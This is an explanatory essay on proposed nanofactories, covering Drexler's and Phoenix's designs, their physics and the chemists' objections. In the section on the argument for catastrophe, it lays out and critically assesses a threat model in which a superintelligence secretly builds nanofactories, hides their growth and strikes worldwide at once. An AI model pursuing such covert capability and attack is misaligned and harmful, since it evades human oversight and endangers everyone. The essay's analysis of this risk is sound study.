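# Nanofactories and the risk of hidden, distributed manufacturing

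## What is a nanofactory, and what catastrophe is it feared to make possible?

A nanofactory is a proposed machine that would build solid objects out of simple chemicals by guiding reactive molecules into place with atomic precision. It is usually pictured as a desktop box that takes in electric power, a design file and cheap feedstock, and later delivers a finished product, such as a computer, a sheet of solar material or another nanofactory. Nobody has built one. The American engineer Eric Drexler worked out the idea in the 1980s and early 1990s, and most later designs derive from his.

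*Engines of Creation 2.0* (Drexler, 2006), an updated edition of the book that made the subject famous, estimates that a 10-kilogram factory could produce 10 kilograms of goods "in hours or less". Its examples include a package of a trillion cell-sized medical devices and a roll of hundreds of square metres of tough, flexible material that turns sunlight into electricity. Raw materials would be the main cost, at about a dollar a kilogram. All of these figures come from calculation. To explain how one machine could make such different things, Drexler compares it to a computer, which replaced the typewriter, calculator and record player because it can arrange bits in any pattern. A nanofactory would do the same with small building blocks of matter.

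### The basic terms

Atomically precise manufacturing, or molecular manufacturing, means making objects from designs that specify the placement of individual atoms. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that looked into the technology's risks, uses the term only for programmable methods of making objects large enough to see and handle. This excludes most of what people now call nanotechnology. Carbon nanotubes and DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold themselves into designed shapes) are built at the scale of nanometres, or millionths of a millimetre, but neither is a way to make a large object from a data file.

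A nanofactory would use a kind of chemistry called mechanosynthesis. In an ordinary reaction, a chemist mixes substances, and the molecules move about at random and react where they meet. Drexler gives the example of a chemist who wants to remove exactly one of the hundred hydrogen atoms on the surface of a lumpy molecule. Stirring in a reagent will seldom work, because small molecules are seldom selective enough to react at only one site. In mechanosynthesis, a tool holds a reactive molecule and presses it against a chosen spot on the workpiece, so the molecule's position, rather than random collision, determines which bonds form.

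Cells already build molecules by following a program. The ribosome, a particle of protein and RNA about 20 nanometres across in bacteria, makes the cell's proteins. Its instructions come from the cell's DNA, copied onto a strand of messenger RNA in which each group of three chemical letters stands for one amino acid. Small carrier molecules bring the amino acids, and when a carrier matches the next group of letters, the ribosome adds its amino acid to the growing chain, moves along the strand by one group and repeats. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), a survey of machines that could copy themselves, gives a rate of 15 to 40 amino acids a second in bacteria, with roughly one error in 2,000 steps.

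Drexler takes the ribosome as proof that nanomachines can build complex molecules under program control, and he is clearly right about that. But a ribosome can do far less than a nanofactory would. It handles only amino acids, adds them only at the end of a chain, and leaves the chain to fold into a soft protein. It also can't copy itself, because its most important component is RNA, which other machinery in the cell has to supply. Engineers call this a lack of closure, where closure is the degree to which a production system can make all of its own parts. Freitas and Merkle count about 10,590 molecular parts in a bacterial ribosome. At full speed, a ribosome could string together that many amino acids in 4.5 to 12 minutes, but it could not make another ribosome from amino acids alone.

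Drexler's first proposal, the molecular assembler of 1986, generalised the ribosome. It was to be a self-contained machine of molecular size that could build almost any stable structure by mechanosynthesis, including another assembler. Freitas and Merkle describe a version he taught in a 1988 Stanford course, a two-armed device in a tube about 200 nanometres wide and 650 long. Drexler never supposed that an assembler could make everything, and *Engines of Creation* concedes that some possible structures would be beyond any assembler. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* points out that the phrase "universal assembler", which critics often attack, appears in *Engines of Creation* only in a section heading.

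A nanofactory does the same chemistry inside one enclosed machine. Many tiny fabricators, fixed in place, make small blocks, which larger devices join into bigger ones until the product is complete. It needs a great many fabricators because one alone is far too slow. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, calculated that a single fabricator placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build one gram. Whoever built the first fabricator would therefore need a way to make many trillions more.

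The proposed method is exponential manufacturing, in which factories make more factories. If a stock of factories starts with mass M₀ and makes its own mass in working copies every T hours, its mass after t hours is M₀ × 2^(t/T), where T is the doubling time. The factory designed in Drexler's book *Nanosystems* would weigh about a kilogram and make a kilogram of product in about an hour. Freitas and Merkle infer that it could also copy itself in about an hour if it could make all of its own components. Thirty doublings multiply a stock by about a billion, so at that rate one kilogram of factory would become about a million tonnes in 30 hours. The formula makes the strong assumption that the supply of feedstock, energy and cooling keeps up with this growth.

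A nanofactory differs from an autonomous replicator, a machine that can copy itself in the open environment without supplied parts, power or instructions, as a bacterium does. A nanofactory stops if it loses its supply of feedstock or data. Grey goo, the scenario in which runaway machines turn living matter into copies of themselves, requires autonomous replicators.

### From Feynman's talk to the enclosed factory

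Nanotechnology is usually said to have begun with a lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman at the California Institute of Technology on 29 December 1959. In the printed text, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (1960), he imagined a pair of remote-controlled mechanical hands at a quarter of normal size. The hands would make ten sets of smaller hands, each of which would make ten more, and so on. The process would end with "a billion tiny factories" drilling and stamping at once. Their lathes together would contain less than 2 percent of the material in one full-sized lathe.

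Feynman then asked whether people might some day arrange atoms one by one. He saw nothing in the laws of physics that ruled it out, and he imagined a physicist making any substance a chemist could write down by putting the atoms where the chemist specified. He expected, though, that chemists would have learned to make everything by then, so the method would be useless. The factories he described were miniature machine shops, and he did not explain the chemistry of placing an atom.

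In a 1981 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler proposed that chemists learn to design proteins and use them to build machinery that could position reactive groups with atomic precision. *Engines of Creation* (1986) added a second stage, in which the protein machines would build tougher machines out of metal, ceramic or diamond. These second-generation machines would be the assemblers. With them, Drexler wrote, "we will be able to remake our world or destroy it."

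*Nanosystems* (1992) replaced the free-standing assembler with the factory. *Drexler Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators* (2004), a press release from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, explains the change. The 1981 paper started from biology, where every production system is also an organism that reproduces, so the early work focused on self-replication. Once Drexler approached the problem as a manufacturing engineer, he saw no need for it. A system of small replicating machines would be complicated and wasteful, whereas tools inside a factory can be simple, and a part removed from it would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket. Phoenix and Drexler's 2004 paper, which the release announced, argues that governments should ban anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine, since industry would lose nothing.

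The older picture survived in novels and films as the "nanobot". Drexler blames it for official American science's coolness towards molecular manufacturing, and complains that the founders of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, the large federal research programme of 2001, excluded the field altogether. He was a party to that dispute, but people do confuse the two designs, and the vocabulary adds to the confusion. Chemists now use "molecular assembler" for any device that guides reactions by positioning molecules, as the 2020 paper *A molecular assembler that produces polymers* defines it. An assembler in that sense need not be able to copy itself or build anything large.

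The change to an enclosed design also changed the danger. Whoever controls such a factory can use it to make weapons, but it cannot escape and consume the biosphere.

### The argument for catastrophe

Most concern about nanofactories is about what people would deliberately make with them, rather than about malfunctions. Open Philanthropy concluded that atomically precise manufacturing would probably make new weapons much easier to develop, and would let people produce them quickly and cheaply from an extremely small industrial base. It guessed that the worrying products would include new kinds of drones and centrifuges for enriching uranium. States might race one another for the technology, and a small group might arm itself on a scale that now requires a national industry.

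Writers on AI risk, notably Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, describe a scenario in which the operator is instead a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field, including research and strategy. It would get the first factory built, multiply its capacity in secret, spread the products around the world and then strike everywhere at once. The argument for this scenario rests on six premises.

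1. Such factories are possible. Physics and chemistry must allow mechanosynthesis that is reliable enough, and fast enough, to build working machines. Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on this, and knew of no generally accepted proof or refutation. The five specialists it interviewed mostly thought some form of the technology plausible in principle, but two of the five were Drexler and Phoenix.

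2. They can make a very wide range of products. The scenario needs weapons, and also the motors, computers and casings of further factories. A machine that could make only blocks of flawless diamond would be a commercial marvel and no great threat. The physicist Philip Moriarty, another of the specialists, expected molecular manufacturing to work with only a limited range of materials, although Drexler's own later designs also keep to a limited range.

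3. They multiply fast. *Nanosystems* proposes production systems that double their capital stock in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. The figure presupposes near-complete closure, because a factory that had to wait for even one imported component would grow only as fast as the imports arrived.

4. They are small enough to hide. Desktop size makes this sound easy, and a single factory might well sit unnoticed in a rented room. The premise has to cover the whole build-up, however, with its deliveries of feedstock, its demand for power and its waste heat.

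5. An AI system could develop them well before anyone else. If several governments had nanofactories by the time the AI did, it would face rivals with the same means of production. The specialists who spoke to Open Philanthropy thought it extremely unlikely that a sudden jump in dangerous capability would surprise a close observer of the field, unless a secret project on the model of the wartime Manhattan Project had produced it. The premise in effect supposes such a project, with an AI system doing most of the science.

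6. They could be used everywhere at once, before anyone can respond. A large stock of weapons in one place is a target. For the attack to succeed outright, the factories or their products must already be near the people and installations they are to disable, and must act faster than any defence.

The conclusion requires all six premises, so it can't be more probable than the least probable of them. Its probability is that of the first premise, multiplied by that of the second given the first, and so on. If, for illustration, each premise had a four-in-five chance of being true given the earlier ones, the conclusion would have a chance of about 26 percent. Estimating each premise in isolation and multiplying the results would be a mistake because the premises are not independent. Rapid copying, for example, is more likely if chemistry permits a versatile factory.

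Doubt about one premise is not a reason to reject the others. If a chemist showed that nanofactories could build only with diamond and a few similar solids, that would narrow the range of products but would not affect estimates of how fast an AI could do research. Several of the premises also describe dangers in their own right. Even if AI systems gained no lead, governments would still have to worry about an arms race driven by cheap, fast-growing weapons factories.

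A premise may also hold in a weaker form than the scenario assumes, which makes the other premises harder to meet. The clearest example is that slower growth requires longer concealment. The build-up from a kilogram to a million tonnes has to stay secret for 30 hours if the doubling time is one hour, a month if it is one day, and two and a half years if it is one month.

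## How would a nanofactory build things?

*Nanosystems* grew out of Drexler's doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991). The factory it describes would take in a solution of small organic molecules and deliver solid objects about 20 centimetres across. Freitas and Merkle describe ten stages of machinery inside it, with larger and slower machines at each stage. Drexler rarely specified a complex system in full, and Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, thinks this choice hurt the book's standing with scientists.

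According to the list of performance figures that opens the book, machines would position reactive molecules to within about 0.1 nanometres, and each would carry out more than a million operations a second. Rintamaki checks the figures in this list one by one. A later chapter of the book puts the waste heat at 1.1 kilowatts for a factory that makes a kilogram an hour.

### Sorting the feedstock and loading a tool

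Suppose the feedstock contains acetylene, a gas whose molecules each have two carbon atoms and two hydrogen atoms. The factory must first pick these molecules out of the liquid. *Nanosystems* proposes to do this with receptors, which are pockets that fit one kind of molecule, like the binding site of an enzyme. A moving part carries the filled pocket into the machine, where a mechanism loosens the pocket's grip to release the molecule. Some wrong molecules would get through, so Drexler arranges the receptors in a cascade, with each step passing a purer stream to the next. If every step cut the share of impurities a thousandfold, three steps would cut it a billionfold.

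Enzymes and antibodies show that a pocket's shape can select one molecule among thousands. Drexler assumes that engineers could make stiff artificial pockets that do the same. Phoenix's factory design doesn't name a feedstock chemical, but he would choose a small molecule because small ones are easier to sort. He also points out that a tool that grips molecules by their shape will itself reject many impurities. Even so, he expects a fabricator to need a final purification stage inside its mechanism to place a billion atoms reliably.

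The sorted molecules then move in a line, all facing the same way, and a mechanism binds each one to a tool. With acetylene, this would mean removing both hydrogen atoms, which leaves a pair of carbon atoms with unused bonds at the tool's tip. In a popular account that Freitas and Merkle quote, Drexler compares the tool to "a single-shot stapler or rivet gun". The tool attaches its few atoms to the workpiece by a chemical reaction and then must return for more. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist who designed several of these systems, worked out on paper a set of reactions for recharging the tools with carbon and hydrogen. Phoenix assumes that some such chemistry will work.

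### Why the interior must be sealed

A carbon atom with unused bonds reacts with almost anything, including oxygen and water. A single stray molecule would spoil a loaded tool if it reached one, and would leave a defect if it reached a bare patch of the workpiece. The working space therefore has to be free of reactive molecules. Phoenix proposes either a hard vacuum or low-pressure neon or argon, which do not react. Low pressure also reduces drag on the fast-moving parts.

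The seal makes it harder to get the product out. Phoenix considers pushing a solid bar through a sliding seal, as Merkle had suggested, but this would limit the factory to products with smooth sides. He prefers to do the last stage of assembly in a balloon whose neck fits tightly over the factory's outlet. The final passage acts as an airlock, which the factory fills with neon or argon to inflate the balloon. Each new balloon pushes the old one out with the previous product inside.

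This problem is worse for a free-standing assembler, because its product is another sealed machine. Freitas and Merkle describe a simple assembler, proposed by Drexler, that would perform about 200 operations a second and build something as complex as itself in about a day. They note that he did not explain how to separate the copy from its parent without disturbing the parent's interior.

### Placing the atoms: vibration and stiffness

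After another tool removes the hydrogen atoms covering the chosen spot on the workpiece, this tool presses its two carbon atoms against the spot. The carbon atoms bond to the workpiece, and if these bonds are stronger than their bonds to the tool, the atoms stay behind when the tool withdraws.

The machine has to position its tools precisely because neighbouring sites are very close together. The bond between two carbon atoms in diamond is about 0.15 nanometres long, and heat keeps every part of the machine shaking. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's 1981 argument that this shaking is "a modest fraction of interatomic distances" in typical structures. Drexler concluded that a manipulator could hold a tool with atomic precision.

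The size of the shaking follows from a standard result in physics. Treat the arm that holds the tool as a spring of stiffness s, which is the force needed to push the tip aside by a given distance. At absolute temperature T, the average energy stored in the spring is half of kT, where k is Boltzmann's constant. The energy in a spring is also half of its stiffness times the square of its displacement, so the mean square displacement is

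⟨x²⟩ = kT / s

At room temperature, the thermal energy kT is about 4.1 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Dividing it by a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre gives a mean square displacement of 4.1 × 10⁻²² square metres. The tip would typically stray by the square root of this, 0.02 nanometres, or about an eighth of the length of a carbon bond.

Occasional larger excursions cause the errors, and these become much rarer as stiffness increases. In a simplified case, the wrong site lies 0.25 nanometres away, and the tool makes a mistake whenever it strays more than half that distance towards it. The displacements follow a bell curve. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the tool would go wrong about four times in ten billion. At 5 newtons per metre it would go wrong seven times in a million, and at 13, once in a trillion. Drexler's own error models are more elaborate because they include how the reaction's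 energy changes with position.

This explains why he proposed arms that he described as "thick and stubby". A rod's stiffness against bending grows as the fourth power of its thickness and falls as the cube of its length. A solid diamond rod 100 nanometres long and 10 thick would have a stiffness at the tip of about 1.5 newtons per metre. Doubling the thickness would raise this to about 24 and cut the vibration to a quarter. A working arm would be less stiff than a solid rod because it needs joints, gears and a central tube that carries fresh tools to the tip. Rintamaki gives the size of the arm in *Nanosystems* as four million atoms.

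The popular account that Freitas and Merkle quote gives an error rate of one in a trillion and describes large products with "just a few atoms out of place". A kilogram of diamond contains about 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so at that rate it would have about 50 trillion misplaced atoms. A structural block could easily tolerate this, but small moving parts might not, and any large machine would need spares.

### Mills, arms and the output of a single machine

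In *Nanosystems*, most of the chemistry takes place in mills, where one belt carries workpieces past another belt that carries loaded tools. The same reaction happens every time at each station, the point where a tool meets a workpiece. A mill needs no computer to direct it and wastes little energy, but the factory needs a different series of stations for every kind of part. The mills would make blocks up to about a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. Programmable arms would join these blocks and make any unusual ones.

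A machine with one arm would be too slow to make even a visible speck, let alone a gram. A cube of diamond a tenth of a millimetre wide, about the size of a grain of fine sand, contains 1.8 × 10¹⁷ atoms. At a million atoms a second, the machine would need about 5,600 years to build it. In a year of continuous work, it would build a cube less than six micrometres wide, which is smaller than a red blood cell.

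An arm made of four million atoms that places a million atoms a second could place as many atoms as it contains in about four seconds. A factory would need about 14 quadrillion of these arms to place a kilogram of carbon atoms in an hour, and together they would weigh about a gram. Most of a nanofactory's weight would therefore come from other things, such as computers, walls, spare parts and the machinery for putting the pieces together.

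### Convergent assembly

Drexler calls the step-by-step joining of blocks convergent assembly. Freitas and Merkle work through a simple version in which eight cubes always make one cube of twice the width. Thirty such stages turn blocks a nanometre wide into a product a metre wide. The factory in *Nanosystems* has fewer stages because each one increases the block size by more.

Freitas and Merkle show that the early stages, which handle many more blocks, need not hold up the later ones, because smaller machines finish each block sooner. Suppose the last machine takes 100 seconds to join eight half-metre blocks. A machine half its size moves its parts half as far, so at the same speed it finishes a block in 50 seconds. It makes two blocks in 100 seconds, so four such machines can supply the last machine's eight blocks. Sixteen machines of half that size can supply those four, and so on down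 to the smallest. At every stage, material moves through the factory at about a centimetre a second. An empty factory would deliver its first metre-wide product after 200 to 300 seconds and could then deliver another every 100 seconds.

These times leave out the chemistry, because the calculation begins with finished blocks a nanometre wide, each of which would contain about 176 atoms if it were diamond. The calculation also assumes that the machines rarely jam. A factory can discard faulty parts at each stage, but Freitas and Merkle report researcher Tad Hogg's warning that output collapses if it discards too many. In comparable systems, the collapse usually happens at a fairly sharp threshold.

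The design also assumes that the blocks can be joined. Drexler calculated that certain bare diamond surfaces would bond seamlessly on contact. Phoenix cites computer simulations from 1997 in which such surfaces bonded, but not seamlessly, and he chose a mechanical fastening for his own factory. His blocks have rows of tiny ridges on their faces, which interlock and spread when two blocks come together. A thin wedge then drops into the gap and locks them. He estimates that ridges 8 nanometres high would have about 47 percent of the strength of solid diamond, and ridges 20 nanometres high about 68 percent.

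### The layout of Phoenix's factory

Phoenix wrote his 2003 paper because none of the earlier proposals, including Drexler's, specified the internal robotics and their control in enough detail to show how hard a factory would be to design. He left out mills because nobody had worked out how many different stations a factory would need to make all its own parts. His fabricator is a general-purpose robot based loosely on one of Merkle's designs. He assumes that it exists rather than designing it, and also assumes that it can build things as complex as itself and takes its instructions from a computer.

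In each production cycle, every fabricator makes one "nanoblock", a cube 200 nanometres wide with up to 1.4 billion atoms. The cube can hold a simple computer processor or a microwatt's worth of electric motors. Phoenix allows three hours for a cycle, or about 130,000 atoms a second, well below the rate in *Nanosystems*.

The basic unit of the factory is a production module, a box about 16 micrometres wide and 12 deep. Two opposite walls are each a grid of 81 by 81 fabricators, which draw dissolved feedstock from the coolant on their outer side and release finished blocks into the clean space inside. Small overhead cranes join the blocks, eight at a time, into larger blocks over four stages. One computer controls the module, and each cycle produces two cubes 3.2 micrometres wide.

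The complete factory has nearly 18 trillion of these modules, which together contain more than 200 quadrillion fabricators. The modules are stacked on either side of narrow tubes, where larger cranes join their products and pass them on. Each group of stacks forms a unit that fits into a bigger stack around a bigger tube, and the pattern repeats up to the size of a table. A block travels at most 1.7 metres from its fabricator to the outlet, although the tubes have a combined length of about 160,000 kilometres. The final product is a diamond cube 10.5 centimetres wide that weighs about 4 kilograms. The factory measures about 94 by 92 by 41 centimetres without its outer panels, and Phoenix estimates that it weighs only 9.4 kilograms because most of its volume is coolant or empty space.

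### Instructions

Phoenix relies on repetition, because no file could list a separate movement for every atom in a 4-kilogram object. A designer draws a small number of nanoblocks, combines them into patterns and fills regions of the product with those patterns. Phoenix estimates that the file for the factory itself would be a terabyte at most, and more probably 100 gigabytes.

A central computer expands the file and broadcasts the same stream of instructions to every module. Each module receives a code for its position, uses it to determine which blocks belong there, and ignores the instructions for all the others. Fabricators move in step when they are making the same kind of block. The processor in each module could be about as complex as the Intel 8086 of 1978, because special circuits do most of the processing needed to turn the broadcast into movements. Even a terabyte of data could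 reach all the modules in three hours at only about 0.7 gigabits a second.

Phoenix deliberately avoids sensors and feedback in almost all of this machinery, partly because some familiar sensors do not work at this scale and others would take up too much room. The fabricators cannot detect errors as they carry out their instructions, so the design depends on chemistry that almost never fails.

Other designers also kept the instructions outside the machines that do the building. Freitas and Merkle reproduce a plan that Zyvex, an American nanotechnology company, published on its website between 1997 and 1999. The plan attaches a huge number of arms to a base that could supply them with power, materials and commands from an ordinary computer. Zyvex considered this design simpler and safer than one that carries its own instructions, as living cells do in their DNA.

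### Power and cooling

Phoenix expects the factory to lose up to 4,000 zeptojoules (a zeptojoule is 10⁻²¹ joules) to friction for each atom it places, about 1,000 to the chemistry and perhaps another 1,000 to computing. He rounds the total up to 10,000, which is 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. A factory that makes 4 kilograms in three hours would therefore give off about 200 kilowatts of heat, as much as a hundred two-kilowatt room heaters.

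The factory in *Nanosystems* would give off 1.1 kilowatts of heat while making a kilogram an hour, or about 80 zeptojoules per atom if the product is mostly carbon. By Phoenix's figures, the bonds that hold each carbon atom in diamond have an energy of about 1,100 zeptojoules. Drexler's factory can therefore run so cool only if its reactions release very little energy or its machinery recovers nearly all of what they release. Mills might recover it, because their stiff belts can force a reaction along smoothly and use the energy it gives back. Phoenix's robots make a large movement for every atom and may lose that energy in a sudden jerk. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than a hundred per kilogram, mostly because Drexler's design uses mills and Phoenix's uses robots.

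Both authors would remove the heat with a liquid that carries tiny capsules of ice, which absorbs heat as it melts. Phoenix's factory would need a little under two litres a second. The liquid has to pass through channels only one micrometre by 16, and the pressure needed to cool a channel rises with the square of its length. Phoenix would therefore divide the factory into eight slabs and cool each one separately, which lowers the pressure to about six atmospheres.

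Supplying the power looks easier in theory. Drexler calculated that tiny electrostatic motors, which work by the attraction between electric charges, could convert 10¹⁵ watts per cubic metre. Phoenix assumes half that density, so half a cubic millimetre of motors would handle all 200 kilowatts. Rintamaki is sceptical of Drexler's figure, partly because it neglects friction and electrical resistance.

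### Radiation and spare parts

Natural background radiation would slowly destroy such small machinery. Phoenix adopts Drexler's estimate that a cubic micrometre of machinery has up to a 3 percent chance of damage in a year. A single fabricator is much smaller, so its chance is only about 0.024 percent a year. But there would be so many fabricators that radiation would still disable roughly ten billion of them in every three-hour cycle.

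The factory can tolerate failures if it has nine units wherever it needs eight. A group of nine then fails only if at least two of its members fail. There are 36 possible pairs, so if each member has a small chance q of failing, the group's chance of failing is about 36q². For a group of fabricators, this is about two in a million over a year. Phoenix applies the same rule to groups of groups, and each level reduces the chance of failure by a larger factor than the last. With four levels, the whole factory should survive a year even if radiation does ten times the expected damage. The spares add about 60 percent to the mass of the fabricators.

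Chemical errors could be harder to handle than radiation damage. Phoenix plans to shut down any fabricator that spoils a block and leave the bad block inside it, but he says this works only if such errors are not much more common than radiation damage. For the two to be equally common, a fabricator could misplace only about one atom in 17 quadrillion. At the popular account's rate of one in a trillion, about one block in 700 would contain a misplaced atom. If every such error spoilt its block, the factory would run out of usable spares within a day. Most misplaced atoms may well be harmless, but if they are not, the factory would need a way to find and discard bad blocks. Phoenix mentions such a mechanism but does not design one.

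### Making a copy, and making the first one

The factory weighs a little over twice what it can make in one cycle. Phoenix allows one more cycle to replace blocks damaged by radiation, and concludes that the factory could copy itself in three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours. Elsewhere in the paper he gives "as little as fifteen hours". The copy would have to come out folded, since the finished factory has about 300 times the volume of one product cube. He describes how walls, cranes and tubes could lie flat and then open like a pop-up book, with the ridged joints locking as they meet.

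All these times depend on the three-hour cycle, which Phoenix calls "plausible, though not defensible". He derived it from Merkle's estimate that an assembler would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms. Merkle's machine received its commands as pressure pulses through a liquid, and its mechanisms could run about ten times faster without that bottleneck. At Merkle's original speed, Phoenix's factory would take between five days and a week to copy itself. Merkle told him that a 15-minute cycle might be possible, which would cut the copying time to an hour or less.

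Phoenix's plan gets from a single fabricator to a full factory by having each device build another with twice its capacity. The first 12 doublings take two cycles each and produce 4,096 fabricators. Three more cycles turn these into a production module, and another 44 doublings, taking at least five cycles each, produce the full-sized factory. The whole process takes 250 to 300 cycles, or about 40 days.

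This is a minimum, because it requires about 60 different devices, each roughly twice the size of the one before, to work the first time. Phoenix says he cannot estimate with any certainty how long debugging and redesign would take, but he expects the whole process to be quick because most of the devices repeat the same few parts and engineers could design and simulate them in advance. He disagrees with Ted Kaehler, who argued in 1996 that the need to test each new product and technique would prevent any sudden change. Phoenix's argument is reasonable for the larger stages, which are ordinary mechanical engineering on a very small scale, but weaker for the early ones, where someone has to connect power and feedstock to a machine 200 nanometres wide. He suggests using carbon nanotubes for the power and two hollow glass needles for the feedstock, and warns that the electron microscope used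 to line them up might damage the machine.

He also needs one working fabricator to start with, and his paper contains no method for making it. The closest he had to a blueprint was Merkle's 1999 assembler design, which would contain about half a billion atoms. Merkle had not yet listed the chemical elements it would be made of.

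## Do physics and chemistry allow such a factory?

Every nanofactory design assumes that a tool can bond a few atoms to a chosen spot, let go of them, and repeat this billions of times almost without error. The best-known attack on this assumption came from Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. Smalley had become interested in nanotechnology by reading *Engines of Creation* in 1991. In 2001, his Scientific American article *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots* predicted in its subtitle that Drexler's tiny robots would never arrive.

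### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Smalley argued that in an ordinary reaction, five to fifteen atoms move together in a space no more than a nanometre across. A machine would need several manipulators in that space to control the result completely, but they could not all fit because they are made of atoms too. He called this the "fat fingers" problem. His second objection, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would bond to the manipulator carrying it and often could not be released in the right place. Smalley thought no better design could avoid either problem.

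Freitas and Merkle answer that many reactions have only two reactants. A surface can hold one while a single tip brings the other, as the researchers Ho and Lee had already shown with a scanning tunnelling microscope, an instrument whose needle can image and move single atoms. A designer could also make parts of 10 to 100 atoms by ordinary chemistry and use the machine only to join them, which would leave more room for the tools. Some tools may stick to what they carry, but that doesn't mean all of them would. The ribosome builds proteins without either problem, so neither can be fundamental.

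Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters between the two men, published in Chemical & Engineering News. In the first, Drexler points out that since 1981 he had proposed positioning reactive molecules, not gripping their atoms one by one. The atoms in a molecule need no separate fingers because they stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley apologised for any misrepresentation and was glad that they agreed about the fingers, though he thought larger building blocks would need even more of them.

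Drexler made the stronger case in this part of the exchange. A tool that holds its load too tightly to release it is still useless, so chemists would have to check every proposed tool. But whether this happens depends on the particular reaction, so it is no general reason to think the machine impossible.

### The "very, very short list"

Smalley then changed his objection. He accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but said enzymes work only in water and cannot make anything unstable in it. Living things make no silicon crystals, steel, copper or titanium. If Drexler meant an enzyme-like chemistry that works without water, Smalley wanted to know what it was, since it had "eluded us for centuries".

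Drexler replied that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Its machinery would keep reactive molecules apart until they met at the intended place, which would prevent most side reactions. Chemical groups built into the tool next to the reactive part could do much of what a solvent or catalyst normally does. He also noted that chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes without enzymes. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who sided with Drexler, cited experiments on enzymes that work in liquids other than water. In a letter that appears in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that no scientist had been willing to endorse the claim that controlled synthesis needs water. That claim is wrong as a general one about chemistry, because manufacturers grow diamond films from hot gas.

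Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. If a robot arm pushes two molecules together, he wrote, they will react, but usually not in the way the designer wants. The atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and the arm controls only a few of those dimensions. He had never seen a convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably. Drexler answered that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer should change the position, the reactants or the neighbouring groups, or make something else.

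A standard result in chemistry shows how much a designer would be asking for. Suppose two reactions compete at the same spot and are alike except that the unwanted one has to cross an energy barrier higher by ΔE. The ratio of wrong to right outcomes is then

wrong / right = e^(−ΔE / kT)

For one error in a trillion, ΔE must be about 27.6 times the thermal energy kT. At room temperature this is about 114 zeptojoules, or roughly a tenth of the energy that binds a carbon atom into diamond. Differences of this size are not unusual in chemistry, so the target is reasonable for any one reaction. But a factory needs a difference this large at every step, including when the tool pulls away, and for every part it makes, including its own tools. Neither Smalley nor Drexler showed whether there are enough suitable reactions for this, and the question was still open when their letters ended.

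### Jones and the case for soft machines

The physicist Richard Jones, one of the specialists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed, engaged more closely with Drexler's calculations. He made his case in the book *Soft Machines* and in an article for Physics World, *The future of nanotechnology* (2004). Kurzweil Library's summary, *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), lists the three features of the nanoscale world that he thought would cause trouble: low Reynolds numbers, constant Brownian motion and strong surface forces. A low Reynolds number means that a liquid's viscosity matters far more than momentum, so a tiny object in water stops almost as soon as it is no longer pushed. Brownian motion is the random jostling caused by heat. Surface forces matter because small objects have a lot of surface for their volume, so they tend to stick together.

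Cells use these conditions. Their molecules drift until they meet the right partner, and surface forces help them assemble themselves. Jones argued that gears and bearings, which must resist the same conditions, would be a poor design. Drexler replied that a nanofactory would avoid most of these conditions because its machinery would be stiff, dry and sealed off from stray molecules.

Jones partly accepted this. In a blog post answering Drexler, he wrote that he would not rule out such machinery in an ultra-high vacuum at 3 kelvin, three degrees above absolute zero, but that he was more interested in what would work in ordinary surroundings, largely because of medicine. A factory does not have to work inside the body, so it could be run cold. Cooling it from room temperature to 3 kelvin would cut the shaking of an arm to a tenth, but would take a lot of power. Even a perfect refrigerator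 would use 99 joules of work to remove each joule of heat, so the factory in *Nanosystems*, which gives off 1.1 kilowatts, would need at least 109 kilowatts to keep it cold. Cooling it to 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, would cut the shaking to half its room-temperature level and take only about 3 kilowatts with a perfect refrigerator.

Drexler meant his machinery to run near room temperature. Jones's *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* lists the problems he thought the designers of such machinery would have to solve.

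One problem is vibration. Jones agrees that *Nanosystems* calculates thermal noise correctly and shows that the tip of an arm can stay within an atom's width of its target. But the arm's base will shake too, as will every bearing and shaft in a complicated mechanism. A base as springy as the arm would halve the overall stiffness. For the earlier example of an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, that would raise the error rate from four in ten billion to seven in a million. An engineer could make the base much thicker than the arm, so the problem looks solvable for one machine. Jones wanted simulations of whole mechanisms, including their mountings, at realistic temperatures.

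One reply to Jones in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, is that probe microscopes already position their tips with atomic precision at room temperature. This shows that heat doesn't prevent such precision, but a nanoscale arm would not have a probe microscope's massive frame.

The parts also might not keep their shape. Designers draw gears and bearings with software that treats a structure as stable if each atom has the right number of bonds and no bond is badly strained. But in experiments, the atoms on a bare surface usually rearrange themselves, and some small diamond particles acquire a coating like graphite. The designs cover most surfaces with hydrogen, which makes rearrangement less likely, but a workpiece must have bare patches while a tool is adding to it. A part does not need the most stable possible structure, as long as it changes slowly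 enough.

Friction could shorten that time by heating the part. Proponents considered this problem early. Freitas and Merkle point out that Feynman suggested in 1959 that tiny bearings could run without oil, and that Drexler analysed the symmetry of atomically precise bearings in 1987. If the bumps on two hard surfaces do not line up, the forces between them largely cancel and the surfaces slide easily. Oil would make friction worse, since a lubricant molecule is like a piece of grit at this scale, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World*.

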